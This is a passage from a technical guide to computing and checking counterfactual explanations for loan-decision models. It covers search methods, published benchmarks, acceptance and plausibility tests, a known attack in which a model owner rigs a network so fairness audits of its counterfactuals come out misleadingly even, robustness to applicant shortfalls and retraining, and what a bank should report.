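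A surrogate that is accurate on ordinary applicants can still mislead the search, because counterfactuals lie near the decision boundary, where its predictions are most likely to differ from the real model's. In Samoilescu and colleagues' tests on census data, LORE, a method that fits a simple set of rules around each applicant, produced valid counterfactuals in only 18% of cases. They attribute this to a poor local approximation, although they had also cut LORE's population size by a factor of ten to save time. The program should therefore check each counterfactual with the real model. If the real model rejects one, the program can add it to the surrogate's training data and search again.

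Gradients from a differentiable model can also train a generator directly. *CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) trains the predictor and the generator together, passing each counterfactual back through the predictor and using the resulting gradient to improve the generator. Guo and colleagues prove that, close to the original input, the gradients for accurate predictions and for valid counterfactuals point in conflicting directions, so CounterNet updates the weights for each goal separately.

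CounterNet applies a softmax to each categorical feature, so its output can be a mixture of categories that has to be rounded to a single category and checked again. It also trains a new predictor together with its counterfactual generator, so it suits a bank that is building a model rather than one that must explain a model already in use.

### What each family costs

The main differences are:

| | Gradient descent | Sampling and genetic search | Trained generators |
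|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients | Labels; scores help | Labels |
| Tree ensembles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-differentiable preprocessing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model runs per explanation | Tens to thousands, with gradients | Tens to thousands | One, as a check |
| Time per explanation | About 0.01 to over 10 seconds | Usually seconds | Milliseconds |
| Training beforehand | None | None, except for CCHVAE | One or more networks |
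| Legal discrete values | After rounding | From the start | After decoding |

The preprocessing row matters even for neural networks. Suppose the bank sorts incomes into £10,000 bands before its network sees them, so the score has no slope with respect to income in pounds. The bank's engineers can run gradient descent on the band number, treating it as an ordered integer, but an auditor has to query the whole system.

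The number of queries can be an auditor's main constraint. A genetic search with 100 candidates and 50 rounds takes 5,000 queries per applicant, or 83 minutes at one reply per second. FlowCF's generator needs one label from the model for each of the 32,561 rows in its census training set, so it would use fewer queries in total than the genetic search for seven or more applicants.

Published run times for gradient methods vary widely. In the DiCoFlex experiments, Furman and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 100 people in 0.12 seconds, while DiCE, REVISE and TABCF each took more than 1,000 seconds. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 2017 method took about one second for 100 counterfactuals. The implementation matters as much as the family of methods, so it is worth timing a method on the real model before ruling it out. Training can also be quick, with FlowCF taking less than 35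 seconds per dataset on one graphics card to train and generate the explanations.

None of these families is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, or can generally prove that none exists. An exact solver can do both if the model is small enough. Sampling is exact only when the program can try every legal row.

### The FlowCF benchmark

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared FlowCF with six other methods, some gradient-based and some model-agnostic. For each of six datasets, they trained one neural network and had every method explain its decisions on the same 1,000 refused cases. The census income, bank marketing, credit-card default and LendingClub loan datasets mix numbers and categories, while the two astronomy datasets contain only numbers.

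The averages were:

| Method | Needs gradients | Valid | Categories changed | Numbers changed | Average shift in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | yes | 100% | 15% | 89% | 0.96 |
| DiCoFlex | no | 100% | 41% | 95% | 0.82 |
| FlowCF | no | 94% | 39% | 29% | 0.23 |
| TABCF | yes | 93% | 46% | 90% | 1.16 |
| CCHVAE | no | 90% | 20% | 100% | 0.76 |
| 2017 method | yes | 86% | not allowed | 100% | 1.11 |
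| REVISE | yes | 72% | 17% | 99% | 0.82 |

The last column gives the average change per numerical feature in standard deviations. REVISE and TABCF run gradient descent in a latent space.

FlowCF changed the fewest numerical features, and by the smallest amounts, on all six datasets. Its validity was lowest on credit-card default (84%) and bank marketing (89%). DiCoFlex's perfect validity is partly due to the test setup, in which the program could generate up to 100 candidates per person and keep those the model accepted. Some of the candidates may therefore have been invalid.

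On the census data, FlowCF's lead in sparsity applies only to numerical features. It changed 49% of the eight categorical features and 25% of the four numerical ones, or about 4.9 features per person, while DiCE changed about 3.2. On the other three mixed datasets, FlowCF changed the fewest features in total. Changing half the categories in the census data also makes it easier to keep the numerical changes small, and the distance measure ignores categories. A person might well prefer a larger numerical change to changes in four categories.

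The count of changed numeric features also includes tiny differences. CCHVAE changed 100% of the numeric features on the census data here, but 58% in the DiCoFlex experiments, which ignored changes smaller than 5% of a feature's range. The models being explained differed between the two tests, but some of the gap probably comes from small reconstruction errors in the decoder. DiCE's step of restoring slightly changed values could remove many of these errors.

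### Does DiCE avoid changing categories?

On the census data, DiCE changed only 1% of categorical features, or about one for every 11 people. It changed numeric features by an average of 2.64 standard deviations, more than any other method. This may be because gradient descent is poor at switching categories and makes larger numeric changes instead.

Other results make this explanation less certain. DiCE changed 16% to 23% of categories on the other three mixed datasets. In the DiCoFlex experiments, DiCE changed 56% of categories on census data. It had to produce many different counterfactuals for each person in those experiments, and its diversity term rewards switching categories.

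DiCE's random mode, which uses no gradients, showed the same pattern in Samoilescu and colleagues' tests on census data. It changed 5% of the categories and moved standardised numbers by 1.76, compared with 0.39 for the nearest real case in the desired class. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi describe the gradient version of DiCE but ran DiCE through CARLA, a library of counterfactual methods. Anyone repeating the benchmark would need to check which of DiCE's searches CARLA used.

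### Limits of the benchmark

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi developed FlowCF and, with others, TABCF. They tuned FlowCF by hand, then used one configuration for all six datasets. They allowed the 2017 method to change only numerical features, which puts it at a disadvantage on data where categorical features matter. Every model in the table was a neural network, so the results don't test how the model-agnostic methods perform on tree ensembles.

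All measures except validity cover only valid results. On credit-card default, REVISE succeeded for 221 of the 1,000 people, so its average shift describes only those 221, who may have been the easiest cases. A comparison of distance should either count invalid results as failures or use only people for whom every method succeeded. Samoilescu and colleagues warn that the second option can favour a method that succeeds only on easy cases.

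### Other comparisons

In the CEL benchmark, published in July 2026, Furman and colleagues found no overall winner among fourteen methods. CADEX, which uses gradients, gave the closest counterfactuals but had only moderate validity on mixed data. DiCE changed the fewest features. CCHVAE's counterfactuals were valid in nearly every case, compared with 90% in the FlowCF benchmark. PPCEF, another strong method, comes from the same research group as the CEL benchmark.

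CEL also compares the 2017 method directly with CEARM on data with only numerical features, where the task was to raise a predicted number to a target. The 2017 method uses gradients, while CEARM uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next one. Both came about equally close to the target, but the 2017 method took 7.4 seconds and CEARM took 69.5. This supports using gradients when they are available and the features are continuous.

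Moreira, Chou and Hsieh (2022), in *Benchmarking Instance-Centric Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, ran four search methods (DiCE, the 2017 method, a prototype method and growing spheres) on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, using 25 datasets. They found that the type of model had little impact on the counterfactuals. The "white box to black box" in their title refers to these models, not to the access that each search method needs.

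Mazzine and Martens's 2021 tests compare methods with different levels of access to the model. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but CADEX produced legal counterfactuals more often, while the model-agnostic SEDC changed fewer features. This suggests that success rate and sparsity should be weighed separately when choosing a method.

### The 2026 case against gradients on tabular data

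*DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient solvers are poorly suited to much tabular data. Many systems in use are tree ensembles, and steps such as sorting values into bands can make a system non-differentiable even if it contains a neural network. Gu and colleagues add that gradients can be noisy or misleading when features are mixed, even where gradients exist. They also reject plain random sampling as too inefficient.

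Their method changes a group of inputs instead of explaining one case. It aims to shift the group's predictions towards a target distribution while keeping its features close to their original distribution. In each round, it picks the few members that contribute most to the loss, proposes several changed versions of the group by random or genetic search, and keeps the best. Leaving the current group unchanged is always an option, so the loss can't rise as long as its weights stay fixed.

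Where gradients were available, Gu and colleagues compared DISCOVER with a gradient solver for the same problem. Lower is better in every column:

| Dataset | Input distance, gradient | Input distance, DISCOVER | Output distance, gradient | Output distance, DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.158 | 0.147 |
| FICO credit | 0.120 | 0.014 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| German credit | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.521 | 0.103 |

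The gradient solver was better on one of the two measures for both credit datasets, and the 80% confidence intervals overlap in all six comparisons. The argument about missing gradients is sound, but these results don't show that gradients are misleading when they exist. DISCOVER also places the levels of a categorical feature at random positions in a continuous space and makes small moves between them, so which levels count as neighbours is arbitrary. Mutating the category directly is simpler when the search is for one applicant.

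### Which method to use

The choice depends on the model, the access, the share of discrete features and the number of explanations. The first of these cases that applies is a reasonable place to start:

1. **The program can list all legal rows.** Up to about a million rows, run the model on every one and keep the closest approval. This works for any model and needs only labels.
2. **The model is small, its weights are available and the case is disputed.** Use an exact solver.
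3. **The bank needs tens of thousands of explanations from a model that rarely changes.** Train a generator such as FlowCF, check every result and run a slower search for the failures. At ten seconds each, 100,000 separate searches would take more than 11 days on one machine. With 94% validity, only about 6,000 people would need one. The generator needs retraining whenever the bank replaces its model.
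4. **The model is differentiable, gradients are available and most features are numerical.** Use gradient descent and test rounded copies during the search. If there are only a few categories, run the descent separately for each combination.
5. **The model is differentiable, but most features are discrete.** Use genetic search for the categories and a short gradient descent for the numbers. For the tenant, the program would try renting and owning as separate candidates and adjust her income within each.
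6. **The model is a tree ensemble, has non-differentiable preprocessing or returns only scores.** Use genetic search on the whole system, and rank approved rows above refused ones.
7. **The system returns only labels and queries are limited.** Start from the most similar real person whom the model approves. Restore the applicant's original values one feature at a time, and keep each restoration if the model still approves. With 20 features, one pass takes at most 20 queries.

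Deciding whether the features are "mostly numerical" or "mostly discrete" takes judgement, because one categorical feature with a large effect can cause more trouble than ten with little effect. When both gradient descent and genetic search are possible, running them on the same hundred applicants with the same distance measure will show which works better for that model.

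## Checking a counterfactual before relying on it

A counterfactual can look like an approval in the search program but fail in the bank's system, or it can be a real approval but much further from the applicant than necessary. The five tests below catch most of these faults and work best in the order given.

### Five acceptance tests

The bank can check a counterfactual by writing it as a row of the original table, with "own" instead of (0, 1, 0) and pounds instead of scaled numbers, and running it through its own system as a new application. If the score is lower than the one from the search, either rounding has lowered it or the two programs encode the data differently. For example, the search might order the housing columns rent, own, free, while the model was trained with them in the order free, own, rent. The model would then treat every tenant in the search as someone who lives for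 free. "Own" is in the middle in both orders, so counterfactuals that end in owning would still pass the check. The bank can catch the error in those cases too by comparing the score at the start of the search with the score in its records.

The next step is to confirm that the row is legal. Each category should have one level, counts should be whole numbers, and every value should be within its range. No feature should have moved in a forbidden direction, and frozen features should match the original exactly. A failure here points to a bug in the clipping, masking or rounding code. The sums of the one-hot blocks should also be checked before decoding, because rounding hides a sum-to-one penalty that was too weak.

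The third test compares validity before and after rounding, which separates failures of the search from failures of the rounding. Suppose a bank runs 200 refused applicants through its program:

| Relaxed row | Legal row | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| approved | approved | 150 |
| approved | refused | 36 |
| refused | refused | 10 |
| refused | approved | 4 |

Validity is 93% before rounding and 77% after it. The 36 applicants in the second row need the rounding repairs described earlier. The 10 in the third row need a better search, unless they have no counterfactual at all. Rounding made the counterfactuals of 18% of applicants invalid, but validity fell by only 16 points because rounding also made four invalid counterfactuals valid. Reporting all four counts is therefore better than reporting only the two percentages.

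The next check is to repeat the search with other random seeds and starting points. If the counterfactuals it finds lie at very different distances from the original input, the search has hit local minima or the optimiser is badly tuned. When Slack and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method, Adam sometimes failed to move from the starting point, and they had to switch to gradient descent with momentum. Someone who ran only Adam might have concluded that those cases had no counterfactual.

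The last test measures how much farther away the counterfactual is than the closest allowed one. For a small sample of applicants, it runs the descent once for each allowed combination of categories and keeps the closest result that the model approves. If a tenant's counterfactual was to buy a home, at a distance of 2, when a raise at a distance of 1.25 was enough, it was 60% too far away. With ten features of four levels each and at most two switches, 50 applicants need 21,800 runs, or about six hours at one second each. An exact solver can replace these runs if the model is small enough. A faster check, which works for every applicant, is to look for a real person whom the model approves, who meets the same restrictions and is closer than the counterfactual. If there is one, the search has missed a better answer.

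### Why a valid row can still mislead

A row that passes these tests is legal, and the model approves it. But the approval may come from a quirk of the network in a region with no customers in the training data, and the tests can't distinguish this from a pattern the network learned from real repayments.

Adversarial examples show how large such quirks can be. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel changes the logit by 0.2 per unit of brightness, some upwards and some downwards. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the logit is nearly invisible, but it raises the logit by 784 × 0.2 × 0.02, or about 3.1, which is enough to turn a confident "no" into a confident "yes". With four features instead of 784, the same change raises the logit by only 0.016.

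*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* reviews several rival explanations of why adversarial examples exist, and this arithmetic illustrates one of them. Others are that the examples lie in improbable regions the training data doesn't cover, or that networks rely on patterns that predict well but that people don't use.

Wachter and colleagues noted that such images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They warned that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what real data looks like.

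A counterfactual can also mislead readers about the features it does not change. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ?

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say that finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example are formally the same problem, but with different motives. Both should be close to the original input, a counterfactual because changes are burdensome for the applicant and an adversarial example because the attacker wants to avoid detection. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) support this view mathematically in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identify conditions under which popular methods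 from the two fields are equivalent, and derive upper limits on the distance between the methods' solutions.

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, accepts that counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks involve similar optimisation problems but stresses that their goals differ. An attacker often wants to go far past the decision boundary, so that the model makes a confident mistake, and rarely cares whether a real person could make the change.

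Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations: they usually spread small changes over many variables, and they don't come from possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. In experiments they cite, changing a single pixel was enough to fool a network on most images, so sparse changes can be adversarial too. Adversarial images also still work after someone prints and photographs them, which makes it hard to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue that explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changed features mean to people. People understand income, so "earn £15,000 more" explains a decision in a way that "brighten pixel 412" does not.

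Their argument fits relaxed categories well, since the approval at (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the min(rent, own) model has no meaning as a statement about housing. But a change to a meaningful feature can also fool the model. In a loan example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, an applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, although nothing about her has changed.

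Someone checking a counterfactual needs to know whether a person who really matched the new row would be likely to repay. The search provides no evidence of this beyond the model's score. The best available evidence is how often similar people in the data repaid.

### Testing plausibility

The simplest plausibility test measures the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real person who repaid and whom the model also approves. This distance needs a scale, because 0.6 MAD may be a lot in a crowded part of the data and very little in a sparse one. Slack and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

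outlier factor = (distance from the counterfactual to its nearest such person) / (distance from that person to their own nearest neighbour in the group)

A factor above 1 marks the counterfactual as an outlier. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, the factor is 1.5. The formula's weakness is that it relies on a single pair of people. If the second distance were 0.01, the factor would be 60, and if the two people had identical records, the program would divide by zero. Averaging over five or ten neighbours is safer.

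A learned density score uses the whole dataset instead. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of uniform random noise. A row's score is its logit for "approve" minus its logit for "noise". For an ideal classifier, this equals the natural logarithm of how common the row is within the approved class, plus a constant. The constant cancels when you compare two rows, so a row that scores 3 points higher is about 20 times as common.

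Uniform noise in one-hot columns almost always falls between categories, so the classifier could recognise the noise without learning which combinations are common. Drawing the noise from valid categories avoids this.

A low score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is an error. Tan and colleagues note that some genuine cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from some groups. A bank that discards every unusual counterfactual would most often let down applicants with rare circumstances or from those groups.

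### Manipulated models

A model's owner can also use the networks that Slack and colleagues trained to respond to a small shift in the starting point to deceive an auditor, even when the counterfactuals look realistic. In their scenario, the auditor compares how far each group has to move to get a better decision and finds about equal distances. But the owner applies the shift when searching for counterfactuals for members of a favoured group, who then get advice that is much easier to follow. In one loan example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

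Training has two stages. The owner first learns a small shift that gets refused members of the favoured group approved, while keeping the network accurate. The owner then holds the shift constant and adjusts the weights so that ordinary searches give both groups similar distances, but searches from shifted data give the favoured group shorter ones. This second stage needs the derivative of the search's result with respect to the weights. Slack and colleagues derive it using the zero slope of the search loss at the result, so they don't have to trace every step of the search.

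They tested networks with four layers of 200 units. In the data on US communities, the protected group consists of communities where most residents are black, and the desired prediction is a low risk of violent crime. The average distances were:

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Sparse variant | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
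| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The last column still measures distance from the unshifted data, so the closer counterfactuals already existed and the ordinary search missed them.

For an unmodified network, the 2017 method gave average distances of 22.7 and 19.1 for the two groups. The manipulation increased the reported distances for both groups, while giving one group shorter distances that the reported figures didn't show. Accuracy hardly changed for the networks built against the 2017 method and DiCE, but fell from 81.2% to 77.9% for the network built against the sparse variant.

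On the German credit data, with women as the protected group and only seven numerical features in the search, the shift shortened the distances by 38% to 66%. Slack and colleagues think the attack was weaker because the search had fewer features. The audit might also have revealed a difference between the groups for the prototype method. The paper reports a gap of 0.06, but the averages beside it are 10.5 and 14.0, which differ by 3.5.

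The attack can work with categorical features too. It succeeded in three of four tests on the German data, where the shift cut distances by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. It failed for the prototype method when the shift could also change categories.

Checking whether counterfactuals are realistic doesn't expose this kind of model. On the communities data, the counterfactuals found after the shift were more realistic than those found without it. Varying the starting point helps, but not always. With the prototype method on the German data, the shift still gave an advantage of about 1.3 times from all three alternative starting points. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also weakened the attack, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was 72% accurate instead of 80%.

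The owner also has to know which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether the attack works against other methods. An auditor should therefore keep the choice of method private where the rules allow it, and use at least one method that doesn't follow the slope of the same loss.

### When the applicant falls slightly short

Even a valid counterfactual can fail if the applicant doesn't carry it out exactly. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prove that an applicant who falls at all short of the changes in the nearest counterfactual will still be rejected. If the bank approved an applicant who stopped short, the point they reached would be a closer counterfactual, so the original would not have been the nearest.

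An applicant who falls short of a target can make up the difference by continuing in the same direction. A change in a feature that should have stayed the same can be harder to correct. If she reaches the target income but loses her job or gets divorced in the meantime, she may have no practical way back to the planned row.

Virgolin and Fracaros tested both problems on five datasets, with hand-written assumptions about what could go wrong, such as savings ending up 10% below plan. They used a genetic search on random forests and neural networks. When things went wrong, reaching the original target typically required 5 to 10 times the planned effort, and on census income data it could require more than 100 times. The extreme figures probably come from plans that called for only a small change. If someone with £10,000 in savings needs £100 more and then loses 10%, making up the loss takes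 about ten times the original effort.

To protect the planned changes, the search adds the largest plausible setback to each candidate's distance. In one example, a heart patient can treat a vitamin deficiency, at a distance of 3 with a possible setback of 2.5, or lower her blood pressure, at a distance of 4 with a possible setback of 1. The totals are 5.5 and 5, so lowering her blood pressure is the safer choice even though its original distance is greater. This adjustment takes no extra model runs.

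Protecting the unchanged features is harder. The program varies them at random 64 times per candidate and counts how often the model still gives the desired class. This sample can miss failures, and this check hardly helped on the credit data.

Robust counterfactuals required between 1 and 7 times the effort of ordinary ones when nothing went wrong. Ordinary searches sometimes found them by luck. For neural networks, the table shows how often an ordinary search returned the same row as a robust one, to within 5% of each feature's range:

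| Dataset | Robust in changed features | Robust in unchanged features | Robust in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Census income | 2% | 52% | 0% |
| House prices | 97% | 80% | 69% |
| Productivity | 89% | 42% | 38% |
| Recidivism | 56% | 1% | 1% |

Because datasets differ so much, a bank has to run this test on its own data. For numeric features, it can add a margin. If an applicant needs £38,000 and might end up 10% below her target, the bank should advise her to aim for about £42,300. A categorical change has no such margin, since she either buys a home or doesn't. For categories, it is more useful to take each one that the counterfactual leaves unchanged but that might plausibly change, switch it, and run the model again.

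In *DiCE-Extended*, Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025) add a robustness term to the DiCE loss and report more stable counterfactuals. The term adds slight noise to a counterfactual, converts both versions to zeros and ones, and measures their overlap. It doesn't test whether the noisy version still gets the desired prediction from the model. Converting the values to zeros and ones also leaves the term flat almost everywhere, so it can't guide gradient descent. In their tuning, changing the term's weight from 0 to 1 changed the measured robustness by only about 0.0003, so any real gain probably came from something else.

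### When the bank retrains its model

A new model's decision boundary may be in a different place, especially where there is little training data. In a related test, Tan and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier trained for the same task, including a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model. On census data, the classifiers' predictions differed much more for rows with low density scores. The test didn't cover retraining one model over time.

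Their method, DensityFlow, steers counterfactuals towards denser regions. The table shows the average share that the seven models put in the desired class:

| Dataset | Best earlier method | DensityFlow | DensityFlow without querying the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| COMPAS | 61% | 73% | 70% |
| FICO credit | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| Blood | 51% | 66% | 53% |

The last column is the better guide to retraining, because nobody can query a future model in advance. In that column, between a quarter and a half of the results failed on a typical model. A bank that retrains the same design should see fewer failures, because two versions of the same network probably disagree less than seven different kinds of classifier do.

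The bank can estimate its own rate by training ten networks with different seeds and samples of the data, then running each counterfactual through all ten. If only four output an approval, the advice depends too heavily on one network. After the bank retrains its model, it should run every counterfactual that applicants may still be following through the new version.

### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the search from the report. For the 200 applicants above, the entries might read:

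| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version and training date |
| Encoding | Housing in three columns (rent, own, free); loans as a whole number from 0 to 3 |
| Distance | Sum of absolute changes in MADs (£10,000 for income), plus 2 for each category switch |
| Weights | Hinge loss with a margin of 0.1; distance 0.5; sum-to-one penalty 1 |
| Rounding rule | Largest entry in each block, with the model scoring any ties; tested on a copy at every step |
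| Restarts | The factual input, two noisy copies and two random points; seeds listed; closest valid result kept |
| Failures | 46 of 200: rounding undid 36, and the search found no approval for 10 |

The report should also state how many applicants each average distance covers. It should distinguish failures where the search found no counterfactual from those where a solver proved that none exists.

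The applicant needs a shorter version. Her letter should give the target with its margin, list the details that must stay the same, and state how long the bank will honour the answer.
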